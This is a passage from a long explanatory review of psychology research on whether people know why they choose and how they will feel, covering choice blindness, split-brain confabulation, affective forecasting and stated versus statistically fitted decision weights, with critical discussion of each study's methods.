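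The researchers first counted words. They expected people explaining a choice they hadn't made to hedge and pause more, mention fewer details, speak less warmly, and perhaps use fewer first-person pronouns, as liars do in some studies. On more than thirty measures they found two differences, both only in the long reports. Nouns made up 8.9% of the words in ordinary reports and 7.8% in swapped ones, and positive adjectives made up 4.7% and 3.7%. Neither difference appeared in the reports from 2005, and neither is statistically significant after the standard correction for running many tests. Chance alone would typically produce one or two such differences across that many measures.

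They also used latent semantic analysis, a statistical technique that treats words as similar in meaning if they tend to occur in similar contexts. They built a 150-dimensional map of word meanings from a million words of Swedish text and placed each report at the average position of its words. This let them test whether ordinary and swapped reports lay further apart than two groups formed by shuffling the reports at random. They say this analysis gave much the same result as the ratings and the word counts.

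The researchers acknowledge that failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none, though they think the overall pattern shows that the reports are surprisingly alike. The same methods found more than twenty significant differences in word counts between men's and women's explanations, which is some evidence that they could have detected a difference here.

Their figures do not rule out moderate differences. In the short reports, hedges such as "perhaps" and "I suppose" made up 6.0% of words in ordinary explanations and 6.5% in those given after a swap. If the reports are treated as independent, the published standard errors mean that the true rate after a swap could be anywhere from a third lower to almost half higher than the ordinary rate. The long reports are more informative, and suggest that people hedged at most about a quarter more after a swap. Silent pauses were twice as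 frequent after a swap in the short reports, and somewhat more frequent in the long ones. People making up their reasons might be expected to pause more, but the numbers vary too much to tell whether the difference is real.

Even if the wording were identical, the explanations could still come from different sources. Johansson et al. note that untrained people can barely distinguish lies from truthful statements by their wording, and that carefully tuned software is right only about 60–65% of the time. They mention this to show how unusually alike their own two sets of explanations are. But liars and truth-tellers certainly arrive at their statements in different ways, and that difference barely shows in their wording, so similar wording is weak evidence that people remember and invent reasons by the same process. The comparison does show that a listener can't use fluency, detail or confidence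 to tell which explanations to trust.

### Other choices and other questions

James Moore and Patrick Haggard objected in a commentary published with the 2006 paper that people care little which of two strangers' faces is more attractive, so a participant shown the wrong photograph may find it easier to make up a reason than to accept that her action failed. They suggested trying the same trick with moral decisions.

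In *Magic at the Marketplace*, the Lund group (Hall et al., 2010) asked people to choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly switched the contents of the containers and asked them to sample their choice again and explain it. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. Those flavours are so different that it is hard to attribute the missed switches to similarity in taste.

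In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) surveyed people on paper about general moral principles and current controversies, then used a conjuring trick to reverse two of each person's answers. Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one of their two. Many argued coherently for the opposite of the opinion they had just given.

The result with moral opinions answers the objection that choice blindness affects only trivial choices, but it is weaker evidence about causal reports than the experiment with faces. Someone who defends a moral position may be justifying it rather than reporting what caused her to hold it. If she believes she ticked "agree", she will give the arguments for agreeing. She is mistaken about which opinion she expressed, but her arguments may still be good.

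Researchers have since extended the method to financial and political choices. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* used it to test whether people recognise the internal arguments that lead to their choices. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reports that many people miss such changes even when researchers account for attention, engagement and social effects. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, young people are no less prone to the effect when the choice is more relevant to them. But *People confabulate with high confidence* (Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider, 2021) concludes from earlier work that choice blindness is rare when people choose between things they know well, such as familiar brands or political preferences. So although researchers can produce the effect with political opinions,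 it probably isn't equally common for firmly held and newly formed ones.

People also infer what they chose from the circumstances. Rebouillat and colleagues describe a study in which participants caught many more swaps when the experimenter seemed incompetent or her equipment appeared to malfunction. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) produced the opposite mistake, in which people confidently rejected the outcome they wanted because they had reached it by the wrong action. In the original trick, a seemingly competent experimenter slides over a card from where the participant pointed. The participant therefore has good evidence that it is the card she chose, and in ordinary life such evidence would almost never be misleading.

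Accepting a swap can also change what people want. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people in such experiments have later shown a stronger preference for the option they originally turned down. This makes the false explanations harder to interpret. A participant who praises the dark-haired woman's eyes may have come to like them in the seconds after picking up the photograph. Her answer may then describe her present feelings accurately, even though she wrongly gives them as the cause of her earlier choice.

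### Interviewing people before they see the card

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, suspected that people can find out how they made a choice if someone helps them examine it. They repeated the face experiment with the Lund photographs and let participants take as long as they liked to choose. In two of the three swapped trials, the participant got the card face up and explained her choice as before. In the third, the experimenter left the card face down and interviewed her about the choice first.

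In an "elicitation interview", the interviewer tries to lead someone back to one particular experience. He asks what she was seeing, hearing and feeling at the start, and when she drifts into generalities or justifications, he brings her back to the moment. Once she shows signs of reliving it, such as slower speech and an unfocused gaze, he asks how she went about choosing. The premise is that people take in much of what they do without realising it and can recall it in this way. For example, you probably made no effort to memorise your first thought this morning, but you may recall it if you imagine yourself back in bed.

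Participants detected the swap in 80% of the trials with an interview. In the other trials, they detected it about as often as participants in the Swedish experiments did. Petitmengin and colleagues compare the 80% with an overall rate of 20.4% in the 2005 study. That rate excludes every trial after a participant's first detection, since anyone who has caught one swap starts looking for others. The 2005 participants who also had unlimited time are a fairer baseline. They detected 36% of the swaps, or 28% with the same exclusion, which is still far below 80%.

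But in the trials with an interview, participants also spent longer recalling the chosen face, and did so before seeing the wrong one. Describing a face from memory in your own words might help you remember it, whatever the interviewer asks. To credit the technique itself, one would want to compare it with the same amount of unguided talk while the card is face down.

Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people can gain access to their decision processes through specific mental acts. The detection rate supports only the narrower claim that participants could remember which face they had chosen and probably what they had noticed about it. Someone who spots the swap knows which face she chose but may still be wrong about why. The tenant who took the last flat she saw that day would notice immediately if the agent gave her the keys to a different one, but she would still say she had chosen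 hers for the commute. The result still counts against treating choice blindness as proof that the original choice leaves no trace.

### False feedback from a brain recording

If some trace of a choice usually survives, people should be easier to mislead when the trace is weak. To test this, Rebouillat and colleagues needed a measure of the choice that didn't depend on what people said. They showed 30 participants a half-transparent face and spiral, one on top of the other, and let them choose which to attend to. The two images faded in and out in opposite rhythm, so a computer could estimate from scalp electrodes which one a participant was following. Participants then saw an image as feedback on their choice. The researchers deliberately showed the wrong image in a quarter of the 480 trials, and had warned participants that this could happen. After the feedback, participants reported which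 image they had attended to and how confident they were.

Participants' reports matched the brain recording in 71% of trials after honest feedback and 57% after false feedback. For the 16 participants who also had trials without feedback, accuracy on those trials fell in between. After false feedback, people were more likely to report the wrong image when the recording had favoured one image only weakly or inconsistently. The researchers infer that people combine internal evidence with outside cues, and rely on the cues when the internal evidence is poor.

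They also found that false feedback reversed the usual link between confidence and accuracy. After honest feedback, 80% of confident reports and 58% of unconfident ones agreed with the recording. After false feedback, 46% of confident reports and 66% of unconfident ones did. So people were more confident, on average, when they went along with the false feedback than when they resisted it.

However, the computer identified the right image only about 78% of the time when the experimenters told participants which one to follow. Suppose it is equally accurate in the main experiment and a participant always reports her choice correctly. On the other 22% of trials, the computer would misidentify her choice, so its deliberately "false" feedback would be true. She would correctly agree with it, probably with confidence, and the analysis would count her as confabulating. Participants agreed with false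 feedback in 43% of trials, so up to about half of these apparent confabulations could be correct reports. The same errors could explain at least part of the reversal in confidence.

Rebouillat and colleagues checked whether the computer's mistakes could explain the effect of weak evidence. In practice trials, signal strength did not differ between the trials the computer got right and those it got wrong. This is a little surprising, since a clearer signal should be easier to decode. They also removed trials in which participants might have changed their minds late, and got the same results. These checks make it more likely that weak internal evidence leaves people open to suggestion, but they don't show how many of the confident "confabulations" were real. Participants also only had to say which image they had attended to, not why.

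### Split-brain patients

In choice blindness, people explain a choice that the experimenter knows they did not make. The most famous cases of confabulation involve something the patient did do, for a reason the experimenter knows. Surgeons have treated some people with severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. Each half receives the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people only the left half can speak. An experimenter can therefore show a picture to only the right half by flashing it briefly on the left side of the patient's visual field.

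Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described the best-known example in their 1978 book *The Integrated Mind*. They showed a chicken's claw to the left hemisphere of a young patient, P.S., and a snowy scene to his right hemisphere, then asked him to pick matching pictures from an array. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left to a shovel. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere had access to his left hand's choice of the shovel but not to the snowy scene.

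His explanation for the chicken was accurate, since the speaking hemisphere had seen the claw and he had chosen the chicken because of it. His explanation for the shovel was false. That hemisphere hadn't seen the snow, so it connected the shovel to what it did know. He apparently gave both explanations with the same assurance. The case shows that a person can give a sincere and sensible reason without having any information about the real one, and without noticing that the information is missing.

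Split-brain cases can't show how often people with connected hemispheres invent reasons for their behaviour. P.S. didn't know about the snow because a surgeon had cut the main route by which the information would have reached his speech, and an intact brain still has that route. Plenty of processing may still never reach speech, as Nisbett and Wilson argued, but that needs separate evidence. The patients are also few, and they had serious epilepsy before their operations. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* notes that researchers have extrapolated from split-brain patients to claim that normal people are often blind to what leads to their decisions. That extrapolation is especially risky because the operation creates the ignorance that the patient then covers up.

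### From possible to typical

In 2005, Johansson and colleagues suggested a radical interpretation of their results, that confabulation may be the norm and truthful reporting may be what has to be argued for. People explained choices they hadn't made as readily as choices they had, and the simplest account would be that they produced both explanations in the same way. Moore and Haggard accept that this is possible.

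The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues more generally, in the National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (2011), that we know our own thoughts much as we know other people's, by interpreting evidence, though we have some extra evidence about our own, such as inner speech and mental images. As Peters (2017) sets out the argument, our impression of knowing our attitudes directly is no evidence that we do, because people who confabulate in experiments don't notice that they are interpreting themselves either.

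If you would feel equally sure whether you were remembering a reason or inventing one, feeling sure doesn't seem to be evidence either way. But it doesn't follow that you are probably inventing. A shopkeeper who learns that she can't distinguish forged banknotes from real ones by sight should stop relying on how they look, but she hasn't learned that most of the notes in her till are forged. She would also need to know how many forgeries are in circulation. Similarly, experimenters who deliberately hand someone the wrong photograph haven't measured how often people invent reasons outside the experiment.

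People may remember a reason when they can and construct one when they can't, which weakens the simplicity argument. The participant who praised a smile on a solemn face was evidently remembering. A swap also prevents a fully consistent answer, since anything she recalls about the face she chose may clash with the one in her hand. Even someone who always constructs her reasons by looking at the photograph would usually be accurate much more often without a swap, because what she finds attractive about the face she chose is likely to be what attracted her a few seconds earlier. Her explanation would often be accurate without being grounded, so the error rate after swaps is weak evidence of the error rate in ordinary life.

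Moore and Haggard argue that experimenters have to work hard to make people mistaken about their own actions, which suggests that people are usually right. They cite a study in which surgeons electrically stimulated part of the brain's motor system. At low currents, patients reported an urge to move, and at higher currents they made the movement. Because the patients hadn't moved at low currents, they can't have invented the urge afterwards to explain a movement. This is evidence that people know what they intend to do, but Moore and Haggard largely agree with the sceptics about reasons. They think that we have no direct experience of our reasons and work them out much as we work out why a tree fell down.

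In their reply, the Lund researchers claimed only that introspection about some kinds of decision may sometimes be confabulatory. They described the broader idea, that ordinary reports are also full of confabulation, as a hypothesis still to be tested. Choice blindness experiments are poorly suited to testing it, because the researchers had no independent evidence of why anyone preferred either face. When a participant is given the photograph she chose and says she liked the woman's eyes, nothing in the experiment shows whether that was why she chose it.

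## People's forecasts of their own behaviour and feelings, checked against the outcome

Researchers can check whether a participant gave to charity after saying that she would, but they can't directly check why she preferred one face to another. To study self-forecasts, they record what a person expects to do or feel, then compare the forecast with what she does or says she feels when the event happens. They can test memory in a similar way, by recording an opinion or a feeling at the time and later asking the person to recall it.

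People's forecasts and explanations may both come from the same beliefs about themselves. Suppose a tenant believes that she hates commuting. This belief leads her to predict that she'll be much happier living ten minutes from work, and after she moves, to say that she took the flat for the commute. If she is no happier a year later, she has some reason to doubt the belief, and therefore the explanation. But the explanation could still be right, since she may have taken the flat because she wrongly expected a short commute to make her happy. Conversely, a man who always orders fish can predict his next order accurately without knowing why he likes it.

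### Level and order

A set of forecasts can get the levels wrong, the order wrong, or both. Suppose a man will rate his enjoyment of each of three evenings out on a scale from 0 to 100, and consider two sets of forecasts he might make beforehand.

| Evening | Enjoyment | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concert | 70 | 90 | 30 |
| Dinner | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Quiz night | 30 | 50 | 70 |

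Forecast A is always 20 points too high, but it ranks the evenings correctly and correlates perfectly with his enjoyment. Forecast B has the right average, 50, but ranks the evenings in reverse. If he has only one free evening, he should follow forecast A, although its high scores might lead him to pay too much for the concert. Psychologists use "absolute accuracy" for how closely forecasts match the actual levels, and "relative accuracy" for how well they predict which levels will be higher or lower.

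### What people say they will do

People typically think they are more likely than their peers to act kindly or generously. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, call this belief logically and statistically suspect, but it could reflect a mistake about oneself or about other people. Suppose 80 of 100 students say they will give to a charity collection, and on average they expect 50 of the 100 to give. If 80 give, the students predicted their own behaviour correctly but underestimated their peers. If 50 give, they were right about the group but overestimated their own generosity.

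A 2014 article in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, describes several studies in which people predicted whether they and their peers would vote, donate to charity or cooperate with a partner in an experiment. It concludes that people forecast their peers' behaviour more accurately than their own.

These studies don't fit neatly with Nisbett and Wilson's view that people explain themselves with the theories they would apply to anyone. Their participants had a fairly good theory of human behaviour but made an exception for themselves. Participants in the dummy-pill experiment typically made the same exception when they heard its hypothesis. If people also do this when explaining what they did, a donor might say she gave out of concern for the cause when she wouldn't have given without the collector's stare.

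Forecasts can be wrong on average and still be informative about individuals. If 80 students say they will give and 50 do, but all 50 are among those 80, then each student's forecast contains information about her that the average for her peers doesn't.

Health psychologists have much more data on the related question of how well people's intentions predict their actions. Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, pooled 92 studies of exercise with 47,548 participants and found a correlation of 0.41 between intention and behaviour. If both follow a bell curve, the person with the stronger intention in a randomly chosen pair will exercise more about 63% of the time. Self-reported exercise may inflate this correlation. *Does Intention Strength Moderate the Intention–Health Behavior Relationship for Covid-19 Protection Behaviors?* notes that, in meta-analyses, intention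 explains more of the variation in self-reported behaviour than in objectively measured behaviour.

A correlation between intentions and behaviour doesn't show how many people do what they intend. According to meta-analyses cited in *Feeling connected but dissimilar to one's future self reduces the intention-behavior gap*, about half of those who intend to adopt a health-related behaviour, such as attending a cancer screening, don't follow through. *Beyond the cross‐section* distinguishes two approaches to this intention–behaviour gap: asking how much of the variation in behaviour is explained by intentions, and asking whether people act on them. Under either approach, a broken intention isn't necessarily a mistaken forecast, because a smoker can sincerely intend to quit while putting her chances at one in five.

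Intentions may also predict behaviour without causing it. Someone who has run every Sunday for ten years will probably intend to run next Sunday and then do so, but habit could explain both. A better test is to change people's intentions and see whether they act differently. *The Role of Psychological Factors in Young Adult Snacking* cites a meta-analysis by Webb and Sheeran in which medium to large changes in intention, averaging 0.66 standard deviations, led to only small to medium changes in behaviour. Someone who says "I went because I'd decided to" may therefore be right but leave out much of the explanation.

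### How people say they will feel

Research on affective forecasting (predicting one's own feelings) has mostly found that people overestimate how much events will affect them, a tendency called the impact bias. In a 2000 study by Timothy Wilson, Daniel Gilbert and others, college football fans overestimated how much their team's win or loss would affect their happiness in the following days. Levine, Lench and colleagues later put the overestimate at 0.71 standard deviations in two of the experiments and 1.10 in another, in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012). By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

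The fans also overestimated how much they would think about the game. Those who first filled in a detailed diary of the time they would spend on classes, friends and meals made less extreme forecasts. Wilson and his colleagues called the underlying mistake focalism, in which people concentrate on one event and forget how much else will be going on.

In a 1998 experiment by Gilbert, Wilson and others, some participants read a summary of a newspaper article about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading all of it. Others read the whole article, answered questions such as how well written it was, and then rated their feelings. This second group felt 0.95 standard deviations less bad than the first group had predicted. Effects in the paper's five other studies ranged from −0.10 to 1.06.

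### A bias or a misunderstood question

Levine and colleagues suspected that part of the impact bias came from how researchers asked their questions. In a typical study, participants imagine an event and predict how happy they will feel "in general" some time afterwards. Later they rate how happy they feel in general, without the researcher mentioning the event. Someone who has just imagined her candidate winning an election may think the first question is about how she'll feel when she thinks about the victory, so her prediction and her later rating would be about different feelings.

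People's feelings about an event can differ greatly from their day-to-day feelings. In a study that Levine and colleagues describe, people kept electronic diaries of their feelings for several days a few months before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and again a few months after. Their day-to-day emotions were about the same in both periods. But when asked how they felt about the attacks, they reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger.

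Three weeks before the 2008 US presidential election, Levine and colleagues asked 394 students who favoured either Barack Obama or John McCain how happy they would feel a few days after an Obama victory. Half predicted how they would feel in general and half how they would feel about the result, and the two questions drew almost identical forecasts. After the election, the researchers again asked half about their happiness in general and half about the result. The forecasts were more extreme than the general happiness students reported, by 1.44 standard deviations among McCain supporters and 0.48 among Obama supporters. McCain supporters had predicted their feelings about the result almost exactly, and Obama supporters felt slightly happier about it than they had expected.

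The forecasts correlated .89 with later feelings about the result, but only .30 with general happiness. The first correlation is high partly because the sample combined people who wanted Obama to win with people who didn't. If feelings after the election varied about as much as the forecasts, an outsider who knew only which candidate each student supported could have predicted those feelings with a correlation of about .74. The students did better than that, so they probably knew something about the strength of their own reactions. But a student who admired Obama might also have based both her forecast and her later report on that opinion, without examining her feelings.

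Other students answered the same kind of question about the next election, and Levine and colleagues asked how they had interpreted it. Of those who had predicted their happiness in general, 75% said they took it to mean how they would feel when the result came to mind, not how they would feel for most of the day.

The researchers also tried making the question clearer. Before an exam, they asked students how happy they would be in general if their grade was lower than they expected. Some students first answered two other questions: how they would feel about the grade, and whether it would affect their overall mood. Among students who did get a lower grade, those who had answered only the usual question had expected to be 1.94 points less happy on a nine-point scale than they were. The gap was 0.63 points for those who had answered the extra questions. In this study, the clearer question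 reduced the bias by about two-thirds.

Sixty per cent of the students expected a grade in the A range, but only 18% got one. This error didn't count against their emotional forecasts, because they had predicted how they would feel *if* they got a lower grade. A study without such a condition couldn't separate mistakes about how the exam would go from poor self-knowledge.

When the researchers asked only about feelings towards the grade, students with disappointing results had predicted an average happiness of 4.34 and reported 4.04. Across all the students who answered that question, forecasts and feelings correlated only .31, so individuals often misjudged how their feelings would compare with other people's, even though the average forecast was close. Levine and colleagues point out that a "lower grade than expected" could be anything from slightly below expectations to a fail, which would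 weaken the correlation even if students knew themselves well.

In a review of 84 studies with 9,870 participants, people overestimated how intense their feelings would be by an average of 0.55 standard deviations. The size of this bias depended on how and when researchers asked people what they actually felt.

| Question about the actual feeling | Average overestimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
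| In general, after a delay | 0.80 | 0.65 to 0.95 |
| In general, immediately | 0.16 | −0.03 to 0.36 |
| About the event, after a delay | 0.37 | −0.04 to 0.78 |
| About the event, immediately | −0.01 | −0.28 to 0.26 |

Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, replied that Levine and colleagues had left out many studies that contradicted them, misclassified others, combined conditions designed to have opposite effects, and miscoded some results. Their corrections raised the overestimate for questions about the event from 0.37 to 0.53 when people were asked after a delay, and from about zero to between 0.35 and 0.50 when they were asked immediately afterwards. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, objected that Wilson and Gilbert had recoded studies selectively, and pointed out that the bias after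 a delay was still larger for general questions. Each of the disputed averages is based on only seven studies, so decisions about a few of them can change the result.

One disagreement was about what counts as a delay. Wilson and Gilbert thought it absurd to say that two minutes spent on something else would stop people thinking about what they had just read. Levine and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the article about a child's death. People who read only the summary predicted how bad they would feel, averaging 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Readers of the full article averaged 4.33 if they rated their feelings at once, 3.41 if they first answered the original study's filler questions, and 2.93 after a two-minute neutral video.

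A feeling can fade very quickly, and the original study probably measured it too late. Levine and colleagues report no significant bias when people rated their feelings immediately, but that result depends on their correction for multiple comparisons. Without it, the difference between predicted (4.92) and reported (4.33) feelings would be significant at the usual threshold, so people may slightly overestimate even their immediate reactions.

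Wilson and Gilbert also suggested that focalism could explain the misunderstanding. Someone who expects an election to affect her greatly might read any question about her happiness as being about the election. Levine and colleagues checked this and found that students who considered the election more important were not significantly more likely to misread the question.

Neither side denies that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general mood. A student who expects a bad grade to ruin her week has overlooked the other things that will affect it. She might make the same mistake when explaining a bad week, and blame too much of it on the grade. These experiments make that plausible, but no participant was asked to explain a mood.

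### Forecasts of ordinary days

Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, studied forecasts about ordinary days rather than unusual events such as elections and exams. For a week, 209 adults in Australia predicted each evening how they would feel the next day, rated their feelings nine times a day, and looked back on the day each evening. On a scale from 0 to 100, they overestimated their positive feelings by only two or three points. When a person forecast that she would feel ten points more positive than usual, her ratings during the day were about 2.6 points more positive than usual, so she predicted the direction of the change correctly but overestimated its size.

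The figures for negative feelings are more relevant to explanations. Participants' forecasts and evening recollections both averaged 29.5, but their ratings during the day averaged 23.7. If the daytime ratings are right, the forecasts and recollections were too high by almost the same amount, as we would expect if people used the same general idea of their days to predict and remember them. This evidence isn't conclusive, because participants ignored over a quarter of the daytime prompts and may have been more likely to do so when they were upset.

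Michael Tyler Mathieu and Samuel Gosling had already found a similar pattern when they reanalysed the raw data from 11 forecasting studies. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?*, their 2012 results showed that people's forecasts were poor guides to how strongly each person would feel, but better guides to who would feel more strongly than others. The relationship was still modest, with an average correlation of .28 between forecasts and feelings. By the same calculation as for exercise, if one of two people predicts feeling happier than the other does, that person will feel happier about 59% of the time.

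Results from students may also not apply to everyone. In *Divergent directions of bias*, Feng and Lu (2026) report that younger and older adults' forecasts erred in different directions.

### Asking someone who has been there

People can sometimes predict their feelings about an event more accurately from a stranger's reaction to it than from information about the event itself. Gilbert et al. (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, asked undergraduate women to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with a male student. According to Time, some women first saw his photograph and a profile that gave details such as his height, home town and favourite film. Others saw only how another woman had rated her date with him, from 1 to 100. The women who saw only the rating made more accurate predictions. This comparison covered only 25 women, but a second experiment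 with 88 people, about reactions to an evaluation by a peer, had the same result. Participants and independent judges both wrongly expected information about the event to be more useful than another person's reaction.

Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009) overstates the result by introducing the study with the line that other people know more about our happiness than we do. The first woman knew nothing about the second, but she had met the man. If most women agree about which men are pleasant company, her rating mainly reflects what he is like. The experiment had no observer control, which would compare the second woman with someone else who had seen the same photograph and profile. A stranger's rating should also be less useful where tastes differ more, as they might for a long hike or an opera.

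Still, the result casts some doubt on stated reasons. A woman who looks at a profile and expects to enjoy the date presumably relies on ideas about what she likes in men. She may well cite the same ideas if someone asks afterwards why she enjoyed it, yet they predicted her enjoyment less well than a single number from someone else.

### Feelings and opinions remembered

People often base forecasts on memories of similar experiences, and those memories are biased too. In research on the peak-end rule, psychologists ask people to rate an experience as it happens and again as a whole afterwards. The later rating tends to depend mostly on the most intense moment and the end, and little on how long the experience lasted. Barbara Fredrickson and Daniel Kahneman described this neglect of duration in 1993. Levine and colleagues suggest that this neglect may help explain why people predict the intensity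 of a feeling better than its duration, since they remember the intensity better.

The wording of the question matters too. Dan Ariely and George Loewenstein argued in 2000 that someone who rates an experience as a whole may think the researcher wants to know how pleasant it was on average. Twenty extra minutes of mild discomfort at the dentist needn't make that average worse. When they asked in ways that made this reading less likely, people took more account of duration. A distorted memory can also be the real cause of a choice. Someone who refuses to go back to the dentist because she remembers the visit as agony may be right about her reason for staying away, even if she is wrong about most of the visit.

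According to research cited in *The hedonic expectancy gap*, people whose forecasts turn out wrong may misremember them as more accurate than they were, and so have less reason to learn from the error.

People can also lose track of their own opinions. In a 1973 study by George Goethals and Richard Reckman, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, high school students gave their views on 30 social issues, including busing, the policy of transporting children to different schools to integrate them racially. A week or two later, groups of three students who agreed about busing discussed it with a fourth student, who was secretly working for the researchers and had come with persuasive arguments for the other side. Most of the students who had supported busing came to oppose it, and those who had opposed it became much less hostile to it.

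Goethals and Reckman then asked the students to recall their original answers, reminding them that the researchers had those answers and would check. Students in a control group remembered theirs accurately. The students who had been in the discussions remembered opinions close to the ones they now held. Those who had originally supported busing even remembered being more opposed to it than the original opponents remembered being. The warning makes it unlikely that the students were pretending to be consistent, and the control group's accuracy shows that students could still remember their answers after a week or two.

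None of the students said the discussion had changed their position, although many said it had broadened their awareness of the issues or supported what they already thought. If someone had asked one of the converts why she opposed busing, she might have repeated the arguments she had just heard, and they might really have been her reasons. But she could not have said what changed her mind, because she didn't know it had changed.

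## Stated reasons compared with a statistical model of the choices

Goethals and Reckman knew from the original questionnaires that their students had misremembered their earlier opinions. No such record exists of a person's reason for a choice. But if a person chooses many times between options with known attributes, a researcher can estimate how strongly each attribute influenced her choices. The researcher can then compare these estimates, called fitted weights, with her stated weights, the importance she says she gave each attribute.

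Nisbett and Bellows could only compare average reports with average effects. When one person makes a hundred choices, the estimated effects are her own.

### From choices to weights

Suppose a tenant compares flats by commute, kitchen and size, and each attribute has a score from 0 for the worst on offer to 1 for the best. The simplest model multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. The total is the flat's utility, meaning how attractive it is to her:

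utility = (w₁ × commute) + (w₂ × kitchen) + (w₃ × size)

People don't always choose the option with the higher utility, because they misread things, waver or click the wrong button. The model therefore predicts only a probability, usually with the logistic formula:

probability of choosing B over A = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (utility of B − utility of A)))

Here e is about 2.718, and β measures how reliably she takes the flat with the higher utility. If β is 0, she chooses at random.

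The tenant says the commute matters most to her and gives weights of 0.8 for the commute, 0.4 for the kitchen and 0.3 for size. A researcher suspects that she chooses mostly by the kitchen, and tries weights of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4 instead.

| | Commute | Kitchen | Size | Utility with her stated weights | Utility with the researcher's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.05 | 0.60 |
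| Flat B | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

If β is 5, she has a 27% chance of choosing flat B under her stated weights and an 82% chance under the researcher's. If she sees ten pairs like this one and chooses the flat with the better kitchen in eight, that result is about 450 times as probable under the researcher's weights as under hers. In practice, a computer searches all possible weights for those that best fit her choices. If those turned out to be the researcher's weights, her stated and fitted weights would correlate at −.62.

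The attributes have to vary independently for this to work. If every flat with a good kitchen were also large, no number of choices would show which of the two she wanted. Real flats often have this problem, so researchers tend to make up the options.

Because the researcher controls the attributes, a fitted weight estimates how a participant's chance of choosing a flat would change if the corresponding attribute changed. This is a causal claim about her choices in general, but a woman who usually chooses flats for their kitchens may still have chosen a particular one for its commute.

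### Early findings of poor self-insight

Psychologists were fitting weights to people's judgements long before today's computers, in a field called judgement analysis or policy capturing. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1977) lists studies of loan officers, auditors, military officers, literary critics and trout hatchery employees. Researchers also modelled US senators and predicted their votes. Linear equations like the one above accounted for most of the predictable variation in these judgements.

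When researchers also asked people for their weights, often by having them divide points among the attributes, the answers tended to match the equations poorly. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein concluded in a 1971 review that people relied more on a few major attributes, and less on minor ones, than they thought. A loan officer might say she considers seven facts about an applicant when two or three of them predict nearly all her decisions.

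But people may know more about their weights than they can express in points. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, tested recognition instead, and found that people could pick out their own fitted weights from among other people's. Recognition is an easier test, though, because someone who knows only that she cares unusually little about money could use that fact to pick out her weights without knowing the rest of them.

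The equations could also be at fault. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that researchers treated the fitted weights as the truth and blamed every mismatch on the person. In an earlier study, he and his colleagues had included among the judges a statistical formula that used seven facts about each university applicant to estimate the probability of an offer. When they analysed its estimates by the same method as the human ones, they detected only five of the seven facts. They would therefore have judged a correct report that the formula used seven facts to be an overestimate, which is the usual finding about people's reports of their own judgements.

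A linear equation can predict a person's choices well even when the person isn't weighing and adding up attributes. Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan showed in the 1970s that such equations fit well almost automatically when more of each attribute is better and the data contain some error. Studies in which people thought aloud or had to look up each piece of information suggested that they used simpler rules, such as counting the attributes on which each option was better. When Slovic made people choose between two options they valued equally, they consistently took the one that was better on the more important attribute.

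Suppose the tenant chooses whichever flat is better on more attributes, and correctly says that she cares equally about the commute, the kitchen and size. One flat scores 0.9 for its kitchen and the other 0.2, but the second is ahead by 0.1 on both commute and size. She takes the second because it is better on two of the three attributes. A linear model with equal weights would favour the first flat by a wide margin. Such a model fits her choice only if the kitchen has less than a third of the weight of either other attribute. If many of her choices were like this, a researcher using a linear model would conclude that she was wrong about how much the kitchen mattered to her.

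Rakow also asked mental health practitioners which of several descriptions best matched how they assessed patients. Many chose descriptions in which they looked at some information only if earlier information made it relevant, or in which a strength on one point couldn't make up for a weakness on another. A questionnaire that made them assign points to a fixed list would have forced them to misdescribe their method. Sher and Winkielman (2014) add that researchers who hope to show an unconscious influence have an incentive to find that people are unaware of it, and that a poor measure of awareness makes this result easy to get. They still think the evidence for unconscious influences is stronger than critics allow.

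### A hundred choices between homes

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) designed their experiments to avoid the older studies' reliance on a single model. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* reports five studies, with 1,144 participants after exclusions. In three of them, participants made a hundred choices, each between two options described by nine attributes in a table. Two of these three used made-up rental homes, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third used real films, with ratings of attributes such as plot and dialogue, and participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen.

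Participants had to wait seven seconds before each choice, so that they would read the table. The instructions told them to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't mention that they would have to report on it. Afterwards they rated how much they had cared about each attribute, ticked the ones they had cared about at all, and named the one they had used most.

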